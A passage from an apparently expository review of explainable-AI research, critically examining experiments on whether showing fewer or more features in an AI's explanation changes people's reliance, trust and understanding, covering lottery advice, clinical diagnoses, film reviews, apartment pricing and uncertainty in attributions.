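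This comparison doesn't account for where people started. Lammert and colleagues adjusted for the starting gap in a second regression, an ordered probit, which suits ranked outcomes. The starting gap strongly predicted the final distance, and none of the four messages differed significantly from the control message. On the model's scale, where negative numbers mean closer to the advice, the coefficient was −0.17 (standard error 0.13) for the guided explanation and 0.01 (standard error 0.15) for the transparent explanation.

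These figures compare each explanation with the control group, not the explanations with each other. If responses vary about equally in all the groups, a rough calculation puts the p-value for guided against transparent near 0.2. In the raw averages, the transparent group was a third of a lottery further from the advice than the control group, but after the adjustment the two were level. We would expect this if people in the transparent group had started further from their advice. The guided explanation may still have brought people somewhat closer, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

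### Trust was highest without an explanation

After the second choice, participants rated their trust in Floka's advice from 1 to 7. The average was 4.65 among people whose first choice had matched the advice, 4.41 among those who had taken it, and 3.32 among those who had rejected it. Their ratings of the advice's quality followed the same order, at 5.28, 4.58 and 3.70. Participants did not yet know what they had won, so they could not have been judging the advice by its results. Those whose first choice had matched the advice may have rated it highly because it agreed with them.

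The control group reported more trust than the guided and authoritarian groups, both among people who took the advice and among those who rejected it. It also reported more trust than the emotional group among people who took the advice, and more than the transparent group among those who rejected it. Showing three features was associated with slightly more reliance and less trust. In *Human Factors in XAI*, a dissertation that includes the experiment, Lammert (2025) takes this divergence as evidence that trust and reliance are different.

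The distinction is sound, but these ratings are weak evidence for it because they also compare people after splitting them by whether they took the advice. Only half of the control group took it. If those people were more trusting to begin with, they would report more trust than the larger, more mixed set of takers in the guided group, even if the explanation had changed nobody's attitude. Selection could also explain the pattern among rejecters. The control group had the most rejecters, and they may have included some fairly trusting people whom an explanation would have persuaded to take the advice, which would raise the rejecters' average trust. Comparing trust across whole groups would settle the matter, but the article reports only the split results. It also compares the guided and transparent explanations only with the control message, not with each other.

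### More than the number of features differed

The guided and transparent messages differed in more than the number of features, so even a clear difference between the two groups would not show that the number of features had caused it. The guided group read a few sentences in ordinary language, while the transparent group read a table, and people may find prose easier to follow than a table regardless of how many features it covers. The guided message also said that the advice matched the participant's risk type, a statement that does not appear in the printed transparent message. The third argument in the guided message may also have depended on the participant's first choice, whereas the table only listed her answers.

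Adding one group that sees three features in a table and another that reads about all eleven in sentences would separate these influences. If the number of features matters, both three-feature versions should bring people closer to the advice than both eleven-feature versions. If the format matters, the two prose versions should bring them closer than the two tables.

Lammert and colleagues argue for carefully selecting the most relevant features, but in their experiment they chose three at random within the rule about direction. This also limits what the result can show about guided explanations in general. They acknowledge the limitation and call for more careful selection in future work. The dissertation nevertheless describes the same explanation as showing the "top three features", but all eleven features had equal weight, so there was no top three. A system that picks the largest attributions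 might produce different results.

Lammert also renamed the guided explanation the "cognitive" explanation in the dissertation. Lammert explains in a footnote that this name better reflects the aim of reducing cognitive overload by showing only some of the features. However, Lammert and colleagues did not report measuring overload, and in the original article they only assume that it explains why the transparent group stayed further from the advice.

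Later experiments by members of the same team have not settled whether showing three features works better than showing all of them. One found that the effect of the guided explanation depended on how emotionally aroused participants were. Another made participants angry and then gave them a cognitive explanation, an emotional one or none. It had no transparent group, so it could not compare three features with all of them.

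### Was the advice worth following?

Lammert and colleagues treat the switching point derived from the questionnaire as each participant's optimal choice. In their view, people have a fairly stable taste for risk but may fail to act on it because the task is complex or their emotions interfere. Advice based on eleven answers can then help them make the choice that suits them, so the researchers count choices closer to the advice as better decisions.

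Holt and Laury designed the lottery for the opposite purpose, to measure a person's attitude to risk by the point at which she switches. On that view, the first choice already showed, at least roughly, what participants wanted, and a participant who ignored Floka was sticking to her own preference. The experiment has no third measure to show whether the questionnaire or the first choice was the better guide to what participants wanted.

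Participants' first choices matched the advice surprisingly rarely. The 80 people whose first choice matched the advice and who kept it were 11% of participants, while two unrelated picks from ten equally likely lotteries would match 10% of the time. This doesn't show that the questionnaire was useless, because a few others may have matched at first and then switched, and the advice may often have been close to the first choice. But it gives little reason to assume that the advice was right whenever it differed from a participant's own choice.

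The best switching point also depends on how much money is at stake. The advice was based only on eleven answers to a general questionnaire about a person's life, so it would have been the same whatever the stakes. In a second paper, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2005), Holt and Laury reported new tests with 216 students. Those who played for the usual amounts made 5.7 safe choices on average, and those who played for 20 times as much made 6.7. Higher stakes thus moved the average switching point by one lottery, more than the 0.6 that separates the guided and transparent groups.

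The guided group's choices were closer to the advice, but this was an improvement only if the questionnaire was a better guide than people's first choices. If the first choices were better, the people in the transparent group who kept theirs were right to do so. Lammert and colleagues say they did not explicitly examine overreliance or underreliance, and suggest that arguments on both sides might help prevent overreliance.

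The article also does not report a test of what people understood, yet it concludes that giving people extensive information does not necessarily improve their understanding. The choices alone cannot support this conclusion, because a participant could understand the whole table and still prefer her own lottery. Richter and colleagues later gave people the same kind of lottery task and tested what they remembered and understood of the explanation.

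## Do people elsewhere follow advice less when they see more of its basis?

Experiments on medical diagnoses, film reviews and car prices use questions with correct answers, unlike the lottery experiment, so researchers can measure separately how often people accept good and bad advice. The results don't support a general rule that people follow advice less when they see more of its basis. In a small study of clinicians, those who saw more reasons accepted more of the advice, both right and wrong.

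### Longer and shorter lists of reasons

That study is also the closest parallel to the lottery experiment. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support*, asked clinicians who were not specialists to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. They typed in each patient's history, symptoms and test results, and a program proposed a diagnosis for them to accept or reject. The researchers had written the eight diagnoses themselves and made four of them wrong. Four clinicians saw every fact about the patient, about ten in all, listed as reasons for the diagnosis. Three others saw only the results of the four examinations.

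Lai and colleagues tested their greyed-out film reviews on many more people. In their first experiment, 118 participants judged whether reviews were favourable. Some saw all ten of the words LIME highlighted, and others saw a display based on the words they had marked as relevant themselves. The second experiment had 161 new participants, who did not have to mark words. It instead used a majority vote among the people in the first experiment who had approved or rejected LIME's words.

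To turn such votes into a display, Lai and colleagues used words that people had approved, and an equal number drawn at random from the rest, to train the model that predicts relevance. They ignored explicit rejections, which were biased against opposing evidence. The model represents each word by numbers that capture its meaning, so it can also predict the relevance of words that nobody marked. Each participant then saw 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

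| Task and display | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, all facts | 12 of 13 (92%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |
| Diagnosis, examination results only | 9 of 12 (75%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Film reviews, all ten words in colour | 93.6% | 44.4% | 74.6% |
| Film reviews, irrelevant words in grey | 95.1% | 31.5% | 81.8% |

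The film figures come from the part of the second experiment in which each participant saw a different random set of reviews. Lai and colleagues report overall agreement and agreement with wrong advice, and the figures for right advice are calculated from those two.

The clinicians' results went in the opposite direction from the lottery experiment's, although the lists were similar in length. But the clinicians' results depend on very few people. One clinician in the full-list group completed only four cases, three of which had a wrong diagnosis, and accepted all four diagnoses. Without that person, the full-list group accepted 8 of 12 wrong diagnoses, one more than the short-list group. Bussone and colleagues ran no statistical tests and called the study exploratory.

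The clinicians' comments as they worked are more informative than the counts. Those with the short list assumed that it showed everything the program had used. One of them objected that the program was "focusing solely on the investigation" and said they would start from the patient's history instead. A clinician with the full list dropped their own hunch because "the system knows more than me". Trust rose during the session for three of the four clinicians with the full list and for one of the three with the short list.

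A guided explanation can therefore lower reliance if users mistake it for the whole calculation and find it inadequate. Clinicians have firm views about what a diagnosis should take into account, but people choosing between lotteries probably have no such views about advice based on their taste for risk, so three features may have seemed enough to them.

Greying out words in the film reviews had a more useful effect. Participants accepted fewer wrong verdicts and about as many right ones, which raised their accuracy by seven percentage points. This is probably because the words people consider irrelevant are often the ones that mislead the model. In the first experiment, for example, the model misjudged a favourable review, and LIME's colours marked "this" and "to" as signs of an unfavourable opinion. The display greyed out these words for a participant who had approved or rejected LIME's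 words, but left them coloured for one who had listed important words unprompted. In the second experiment, greying raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct verdict from 35.9% to 43.5% in reviews the model got wrong, but barely changed it in reviews the model got right (77.7% to 79.2%).

The benefit didn't appear with every set of reviews. In the first experiment, Lai and colleagues gave everyone the same 20 reviews, and selection did not significantly change accuracy or overreliance. They gave that set to two more groups in the second experiment and again found no improvement. People's mistakes in the first experiment clustered on two of those reviews, so the set was a poor basis for general conclusions. The random sets are better evidence, but they come from a single comparison with about 40 people in each group.

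Half the advice in the experiment was wrong, so there were more mistakes for greying to prevent than there would be at the model's real accuracy of 85%. At that accuracy, if people accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, greying would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%, a gain of three points instead of seven.

The experiment also does not show that fewer highlighted words are better, because no group saw the same number of words greyed out at random. The improvement could have come from the smaller number of coloured words or from the human judgement about which to keep. The change in what the highlights supported favours the second explanation.

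### Adding features to bare advice

More recent experiments mostly compare showing an explanation with showing none. In Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues' *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), 200 people judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. For 102 of them, the screen also showed a limited number of features with their SHAP attributions. The AI had been 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that half of its advice was wrong.

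In a study by Matschak and colleagues, participants switched from a wrong first answer to right advice 0.6 times on average, and from a right first answer to wrong advice 1.0 times, so the AI did them slightly more harm than good.

After the twelve cars, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how far they held it responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then fitted a model of how these ratings related to harmful switches. Among people who gave the AI equal credit for competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But people who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful switches. In the model's coefficients:

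−0.26 (direct) + 0.21 (through trust) + 0.22 (through responsibility) = +0.17

Overall, people who found the AI more transparent made more harmful switches. The total for helpful switches was also +0.17, though the model gave no reliable evidence that trust or responsibility explained it. These people seem to have switched more often whether or not the advice was right.

Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants saw explanations, but most of their argument concerns how transparent the AI felt, which they did not assign. Participants gave their ratings after making all their choices, so someone who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent partly to justify following it. Being assigned explanations had a weaker effect. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the twelve cars than people without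 (p ≈ 0.14), and fewer than 0.1 more helpful ones. The experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations might cause overreliance, but it does not establish that these explanations did.

Other comparisons of this kind have equally mixed results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 people AI advice with important features, examples of similar cases, both, or neither. None of the explanations improved reliance over advice alone. People relied more on wrong advice when the explanation included examples, even though examples appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

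Casolin and colleagues also describe two earlier results that differ. Schemmer and colleagues found that showing features made people more likely to correct a wrong first answer when the advice was right, and no less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues re-examined four of their own studies and found that explanations made people more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice.

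### Details about the method or the track record

Transparency can also mean telling people how a system works in general or how well it has done in the past. People often cite results about these kinds of transparency when arguing about showing features, but those results concern different information.

Kizilcec's 2016 experiment in *How Much Information?* involved 103 people on an online course who had their essays graded by fellow students. An algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short account of the adjustment and its purpose. A third read that account and also saw the raw grades and how the algorithm had changed them. Everyone then rated the grading on four questions, and Kizilcec averaged the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

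| What the student saw | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Final grade and method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Final grade, method and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all students, the level of transparency made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42). Its effect depended on whether students got the grade they expected. Those who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system less than the others did when they saw the grade alone or saw everything, but not when they read only about the method. Kizilcec concludes that designers should avoid both too little and too much transparency.

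The experiment only loosely supports that conclusion. Students who were given the account of the method read that the algorithm corrected for bias, which may have reassured them however long the account was. The raw grades were a different kind of information and may have reminded students how their peers had marked them. The students also had no advice to follow and no decision to make, so the experiment did not directly measure reliance.

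*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) reports five experiments on advice-taking. People generally followed advice more when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed identical advice came from a person. The paper calls this difference algorithm appreciation. It persisted when people saw a summary of how large the algorithm's past errors had been, but shrank when they saw the past performance in a more elaborate format.

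This is the best-known evidence that detail can reduce advice-taking. But it varied the adviser's record, and people who study a record of past errors learn something about the adviser's reliability that a list of features does not contain. Algorithm appreciation is also the difference between how much people follow an algorithm's advice and how much they follow a person's, so it can shrink without people ignoring the algorithm.

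Pinzger (2025), in *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, asked participants to forecast sales by weighing advice from a product manager and from a data scientist who used an algorithm. In one of his two experiments, participants read about the algorithm's general method at a low, medium or high level of detail. More information increased the weight they gave the algorithm-based advice, but only up to a threshold.

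Pinzger describes the relationship as concave, meaning that each addition brings a smaller increase. This is evidence of diminishing returns but not necessarily of harm from too much detail, because a concave curve may level off without turning down. The outcome was the weight given to the algorithm, so a higher value is an improvement only if the algorithm's forecasts were better than the manager's.

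### Why the results conflict

In these experiments, "transparency" refers to several different changes to what people see. Bussone and colleagues added facts about the patient, Kizilcec added raw grades, and You and colleagues changed the presentation of past errors. Even when the information was about features, its amount changed along with something else. The short list in the clinical study left out whole categories of evidence, and the lottery experiment compared sentences with a table. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of features by itself, but in the model rather than the explanation.

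The quality of the advice matters as much. Lammert and colleagues treated the lottery advice as right for everyone, so on their measures any display that makes people more compliant looks like a success. The clinical study would have given the same impression with a more accurate program. Suppose clinicians always accepted right and wrong diagnoses at the rates in the table above. If the program were right half the time, they would decide correctly about 60% of the time with the full list and 58% with the short one. If it were right nine times in ten, the figures would be 86% and 72%, and the full list would look far better. The clinicians would be no better at spotting errors in either case, but with the more accurate program they would benefit from agreeing more often.

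Studies that measure only trust don't show whether people follow advice less, because trust and reliance don't always change together. In Kizilcec's experiment, trust fell when disappointed students saw the raw grades, but they may not have relied less on the system. Trust and reliance moved together among Bussone and colleagues' clinicians, but in the lottery experiment the group with the highest trust had the smallest share of people who took the advice.

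Trust may also depend more on learning how an AI's predictions turned out than on seeing the reasons for them. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* describes a prediction experiment that varied how interpretable the AI was and whether people learned the outcomes. Interpretability did not reliably raise trust. Learning the outcomes had a larger and more consistent effect on trust, but neither improved people's performance much. Participants in Matschak and colleagues' study never found out how well they were doing, so they had little besides the explanation and their own knowledge of cars to judge the AI by.

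Averages can also hide opposite reactions. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) showed people how an emotion-detection system worked. Some participants then thought it was more accurate, and others thought it was less accurate. A study whose participants mostly start out sceptical could therefore find that transparency helps, while a study with more credulous participants could find the opposite.

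### Does overload explain lower reliance?

Lammert and colleagues attributed their result to overload but reported no measure of it. To test this explanation, an experiment has to measure how demanding each display is and check whether the difference in demand accounts for the difference in reliance. Bussone and colleagues, Kizilcec, and Matschak and colleagues report no such measure either. Matschak and colleagues also limited the number of features in their display to avoid overload, so they could not observe it.

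You et al. suggest that mental load may explain why the elaborate record of past errors reduced algorithm appreciation. Consistent with this, they found that people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking also showed less algorithm appreciation. But the record could also have made the algorithm's errors more vivid, which would make people more cautious without overloading them.

Kizilcec's students rated their understanding of the grading higher when they read only about the method than when they also saw the raw grades. Too much information may have confused them, or, as Kizilcec suggests, the raw grades may have drawn their attention back to an outcome they thought unfair. Ratings of understanding aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, particularly when they come from disappointed students who may have preferred to find the system incomprehensible.

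Lai and colleagues measured workload using ratings of mental demand, success and negative feelings from a standard questionnaire. In their first experiment, people with selected explanations found the work more demanding than people with the full set, probably because they first had to mark relevant words themselves. In the second experiment, which dropped that step, neither workload nor the time people took (p = 0.76) differed significantly between the displays. Yet overreliance fell by 13 points with the random sets of reviews.

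Selection can therefore change reliance without a detectable change in load, so a benefit from selected features is not in itself evidence of overload. This doesn't rule out overload in the lottery experiment. The greyed words stayed on the screen, so the selected display may have been no easier to read, and a modest difference could go undetected with a few ratings from about 40 people per group.

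The clinicians showed little sign of having too much to read. Several asked to also see the signs that counted against a diagnosis, the weight of each finding, or the other disorders the program had considered. A list of about ten facts was manageable for people who handle such facts every day, but it might be harder for someone reading for the first time how her political views relate to her willingness to take risks.

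Overload also does not predict whether reliance will rise or fall. Casolin and colleagues summarise a rival account by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the consequences of accepting a mistake. If checking is hard and mistakes matter little, they accept the advice without checking the explanation. In five studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that easier explanations could reduce overreliance and that people used explanations more when accuracy paid more. On this account, a long and difficult list should increase reliance, whereas Lammert and colleagues expected it to reduce reliance.

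Both could be right if people who stop reading do whatever takes the least effort. In the lottery experiment, participants had already recorded a choice, and keeping it was easiest. The clinicians had a diagnosis to accept or reject, and accepting it was easier than finding another. The same overload could then reduce reliance among people who have already made a choice and increase it among those who have not. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments compared the two situations, but it would explain why longer lists of similar length were associated with opposite results.

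## Do people understand a system better when they see every feature?

Seeing every feature sometimes helps people understand a system, depending on how large the model is and what people have to do with their knowledge. In experiments on apartment prices, seeing the whole model made people better at predicting its output when it had two features but not when it had eight. Seeing inside the model also tended to make people less likely to correct one of its worst mistakes. A much smaller study, of a music recommender, supports fuller explanations. These results are hard to compare because researchers use "understanding" to mean several abilities, and people who have one don't always have the others.

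### Four tests of understanding

Researchers can test understanding by asking people to recall the features, say which way each one pushed the output, predict the output, or notice the system's errors. Suppose the woman with ten answers said her health was good, which counts towards risk, but the system recorded it as poor. Her score should be 7, but the system gives her 6 and lists health among her four risk-averse features.

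She listens to the whole explanation and believes it. Afterwards she names all ten features and says which side the explanation put each one on. When a researcher asks what the system would recommend if one more of her answers had counted towards risk, she correctly says 7. She passes all three tests without noticing the error.

A friend who gave the same answers hears the same faulty explanation. He remembers only health, because he knows he isn't ill. He can't name the other nine features or predict anything, but he has noticed that the explanation is wrong about health. If he then moves health to the risk-seeking side, where it belongs, a researcher who compares his answers with the explanation will mark him wrong.

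A guided explanation makes some of these tests easier and others harder. Three features are easier to remember than ten, but nobody can work out a ten-feature score from three of them. If the system picks the three at random, there is only a 30% chance that it shows health, and the friend has nothing to object to unless it does.

### Ten features, one at a time

In the first version of a study by Richter and colleagues, 24 students spent five minutes reliving a frightening or happy event before making a choice in a lottery task. A virtual robot called Flobi then explained all ten features, with sentences such as "Because your political orientation is rather left, you are presumably less risk friendly". Afterwards the students recalled the features and sorted them by direction. Richter, Schütze and colleagues later published a larger version, *Influence of prior and task-generated emotions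 on XAI explanation retention and understanding*, which analysed data from 43 people.

People remembered little of the list. In the larger version, software that reads facial expressions detected no emotional reaction during 200 of the 430 feature explanations, and participants later recalled 30% of the features in those 200. At that rate, someone who hears about ten features would recall three, the same number that the guided explanation in the lottery experiment contained. Gender, health and political orientation were among the easiest to recall.

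The students did better at sorting. The statistical model in the first version implies that a typical student sorted the reference feature correctly about 74% of the time if it had caused no emotional reaction, compared with 50% by guessing. But the students knew their own answers, and they could have inferred from common sense that taking risks at work counts towards risk. No group sorted the features without hearing the explanation, so we can't tell how much of this knowledge came from Flobi.

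Worries about money were an exception. The same model estimates that people answered correctly for this feature about 22% of the time, well below the rate expected from guessing. In the larger version, it was one of the four features people recalled most readily, and the only one they sorted significantly worse than the reference feature. Perhaps "worries" sounds like a reason for caution even to people who have none.

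Emotional reactions during an explanation were also associated with worse sorting. In the larger version, each reaction went with about 27% lower odds of a correct answer (p = 0.022). The reactions may not have caused the mistakes, since a student who found a feature puzzling might both react to it and sort it wrongly.

The first version's test for differences between features gave F(9, 220) = 3.51. The 220 is the number of answers, 240 (24 students times ten features), minus 20 averages, one for each feature in each emotion group. The test therefore treats each student's ten answers as if they came from ten different students. This is especially a problem when comparing fear with happiness, because that comparison has only 24 independent data points, one per student. Neither version found a significant overall effect of the induced emotion on sorting.

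Because of a programming error, Flobi gave most participants a wrong explanation of one feature, attitude towards the future. In the first version, 80% of the fear group (12 of 15) later agreed with the wrong explanation, compared with 44% of the happy group (4 of 9; Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.10). In the larger version, the gap was smaller, at 80% against 57% (p ≈ 0.12). The counts are too small to establish that fear made any difference. If it did, it may have made people less likely to check what they heard or, as Richter and colleagues suggest, affected how they remembered their own earlier answers.

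The overall figure is more informative. In both versions, about two thirds of participants agreed with Flobi about this feature, even though it concerned their own attitudes and they had answered the question themselves shortly before. Seeing every feature gave them a chance to catch the error, but most did not catch it. The researchers also scored sorting by whether it matched the explanation, so anyone who noticed the error and sorted the feature correctly would have lost a point for understanding.

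Every participant heard the full list, so the study can't show whether people would have understood a guided explanation better.

### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the same people on predicting a model's output and detecting its errors. In their first apartment experiment, 998 participants used a model with two or eight features, visible or hidden. For each of twelve apartments, they guessed the model's output, saw it, and then gave their own price. Another 252 people estimated prices without a model. The table shows average errors and distances for the ten ordinary apartments.

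| Model | Error in predicting the model's output | Distance of own estimate from the model | Error in estimating the real price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

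Seeing how the two-feature model worked cut people's error in predicting its output by more than a third. Seeing how the eight-feature model worked did not help, and people who saw this did slightly worse than people who couldn't. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

The difficulty of the arithmetic probably explains much of this. With two features, people could multiply the number of bathrooms by $350,000 and the square feet by $1,000. With eight, they had to add up many more terms, including a confusing one that subtracted money for each extra room to correct for overlap with the number of bedrooms. People who couldn't see the coefficients had to rely on the model's earlier predictions, which were a slightly better guide than the eight coefficients.

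The two-feature group saw a complete small model, but the result is also relevant to guided explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave bathrooms and square footage the same coefficients in both models, and chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. People shown only those two terms of the eight-feature model could therefore have predicted its output for these apartments. So a short explanation can support good predictions when the missing features have little effect or cancel out. Leaving out seven features of the ten-question score would harm predictions far more, because every feature in it counts equally.

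People who could see the models' coefficients were better at predicting the models' output but no better at detecting errors. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the models priced it much too high because they gave bathrooms so much weight. People who could see the coefficients estimated its price at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for people who could not. The first group stayed significantly closer to the model's bad prediction (p = 0.003), even though they could see the coefficient that caused it.

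In a third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price every apartment before hearing about the model, and the difference disappeared. These participants had already looked closely at the apartments. They also saw their own earlier estimate when they made their final one, whereas people in the first two experiments saw their guess of what the model would predict. People who had guessed the model's output accurately were looking at a price that was far too high, which may have pulled their own estimates in the wrong direction.

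The fourth experiment therefore dropped the guessing step. Half of its 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they could see its coefficients, but with the warning there was no significant difference. Seeing the coefficients thus seems to distract people from the apartment.

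Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. Two coefficients are not much to read, so distraction seems a better description. The experiments did not measure overload or distraction.

### The case for completeness

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) provides the main evidence that fuller explanations improve understanding. The researchers separated an explanation's completeness (how much of the system it covers) from its soundness (how truthful each part is). Seventeen people listened to songs chosen by a program, which first found artists through listeners with similar tastes and then picked songs by features such as tempo and loudness. Participants had explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it.

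The most complete explanations covered 15 similar listeners instead of five and added the program's confidence in each choice and a diagram of the whole process. The soundest ones described the program's actual method for choosing songs, which combined 100 decision trees. The least sound ones instead described a simple imitation of that method, which gave a single feature as the reason for each song. Kulesza and colleagues scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

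The four participants who received the fullest and soundest explanations earned three of the top four scores, although the researchers had expected these explanations to overwhelm people. The two groups with highly complete explanations named more features that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not use (4.6 against 6.3). Sound explanations that left out much of the process produced some of the worst scores. People who received complete explanations with only one feature per song understood the program fairly well but trusted the explanations least. One of them couldn't see why loudness kept coming up.

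Each group had four or five people, and everyone received the full list of song features the program could use. The more complete explanations gave more kinds of information about the process, so the study can't show that people learn more from ten features than from three. The full list also didn't prevent false beliefs, as every participant at some point assumed that the program used something it had no access to, such as the singer's tone of voice. The clinicians who took a short list of reasons for the whole calculation made the opposite mistake, assuming that the system used less information than it did.

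Detail may have helped here and not in the apartment study because the participants' tasks differed. Kulesza and colleagues' participants had sessions of up to two hours, could leaf back through the sheets, and had to describe a process in words. Participants in the apartment study had to produce a number quickly from a sum of eight terms.

Newer experiments suggest that the form of an explanation matters as well as its length. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how an AI would classify wines or mushrooms described by six attributes. Attribute weights helped most with wine, where the effects were fairly linear, while if-then rules helped most with mushrooms, where they were not. People found it harder to change the AI's answer by altering one attribute than to predict its answer for a given case. They also used rules less accurately from memory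 than when they could read them, so testing people after the explanation is gone may underestimate how useful it was on the screen.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used artificial graphs so that participants could not interpret them from common sense or experience. The 200 participants saw highlights marking the parts of each graph that an AI had supposedly used, practised on 20 graphs with feedback, and then predicted the AI's decisions on 20 more. Depending on the group, the highlights matched the relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some people predicted well above chance. Some participants could predict the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it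 had used.

### What people read into an explanation

A list of every feature can still leave out information, such as whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice such gaps in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They showed 200 people explanations of models that estimated disease risk from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, participants judged two statements, only one of which could be decided from the explanation. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer".

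One explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model, and 68% of participants correctly judged statements about what it showed, such as whether glucose was the most important factor. The chart did not show whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. The correct response to a statement that increasing body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk was therefore "cannot infer". The published coefficients imply that only about one in five people chose it, fewer than the one in three expected from guessing. People who drew the unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who chose "cannot infer".

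Participants probably inferred the direction of each feature's effect from what they knew about health. Users don't have to do this if the display marks each feature as risk-seeking or risk-averse, so listing all the features with their directions should be safer than listing only their importance.

Partial explanations led to a different error. Two of the explanations covered only two measurements each, and people tended to assume that these were the most important. Users of the guided explanation in the lottery experiment may have assumed the same about their three features, although the system had chosen those features largely at random. Researchers could easily test the effect of adding a sentence that tells users this.

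Test results suggest that people can see a whole model and still be unable to use the information in it. When people saw the full equation or decision tree, only half correctly judged a statement about what it showed, compared with 85% when they saw a chart of how two measurements affected the result. The questions differed between explanations, so these percentages don't measure exactly how much harder one explanation was than another.

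*Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) found that a short list can mislead people even when it improves their general understanding. Participants who saw a redesigned explanation of a game-playing program scored higher on knowing how the program worked than those who saw the original. But when they predicted the program's next move, they more often chose from a list of the top five moves on the previous turn. On one turn, the game had changed and the right move was not on the list. Only 8 of 35 people with the redesigned explanation predicted it, compared with 20 of 34 with the original. This result is for a single move, so it doesn't show that the redesign made predictions worse in general.

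### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for a test of it, though they are easier to collect. Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, showed 293 people screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. Some saw a short written explanation, others a graph with similar information, and others no explanation. Participants rated how well they understood each app and then chose the best of four descriptions of how it worked.

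Based on the published averages, people answered about 82% of questions correctly with text explanations, 69% with graphs and 58% with no explanation. Only text did significantly better than no explanation. Neither text nor graphs significantly raised people's ratings of how well they understood the apps, which averaged about 6 out of 7 across the study. The correlation between these ratings and test scores was just 0.13.

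The advantage of text is another reason to suspect that format affected the results of the lottery experiment, where only the transparent explanation used a table. But Hein and colleagues' test may have favoured text, because the correct answer was a written description that readers could match to the words they had just seen.

Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings tracked how accurately they could predict the AI's decisions only when the explanations were fully correct. The ratings were not a useful guide to accuracy when the explanations were flawed, even though those are the explanations users most need to question.

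The explanation people find most comfortable is not always the one they learn most from. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports an experiment in which users preferred summaries of an AI's training data because they felt comfortable with them. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people criticise the data better than a summary did. People who could open the detail step by step took in much more of it and reported about the same mental load as people who saw summaries. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest hiding a model's coefficients until the user asks for them. An explanation of a recommendation based on ten features could start with three and let the user open the other seven, but the user would need to know that the others exist and have some reason to look.

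## What changes when the system is unsure of its output or its explanation?

The displays described so far give each feature's effect as a single number or direction, even though the effect is often uncertain because an input is missing, out of date or badly measured. A designer can show this uncertainty or play down the uncertain features. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) found that people decided better and trusted the system more when it played such features down, although the system's advice in their experiment was always right.

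### Three kinds of uncertainty

Outcome uncertainty is randomness in the result itself. In the lottery task, a 60% chance of winning stays at 60% however good the advice is. Output uncertainty is doubt about whether the model's recommendation or prediction is right. Attribution uncertainty is doubt about how much each feature contributed to that output.

Each kind of uncertainty can occur without the others. In the ten-question score, every answer moves the score by half a point, so the attributions are exact as long as the system has recorded the answers correctly. The recommended level may still be wrong for the woman, since ten answers may be a poor guide to her taste for risk. Now suppose a model weights savings and property equally, and its data include a man's total wealth but not how he divides it between the two. Its output is then certain, even though the attributions for savings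 and property are uncertain.

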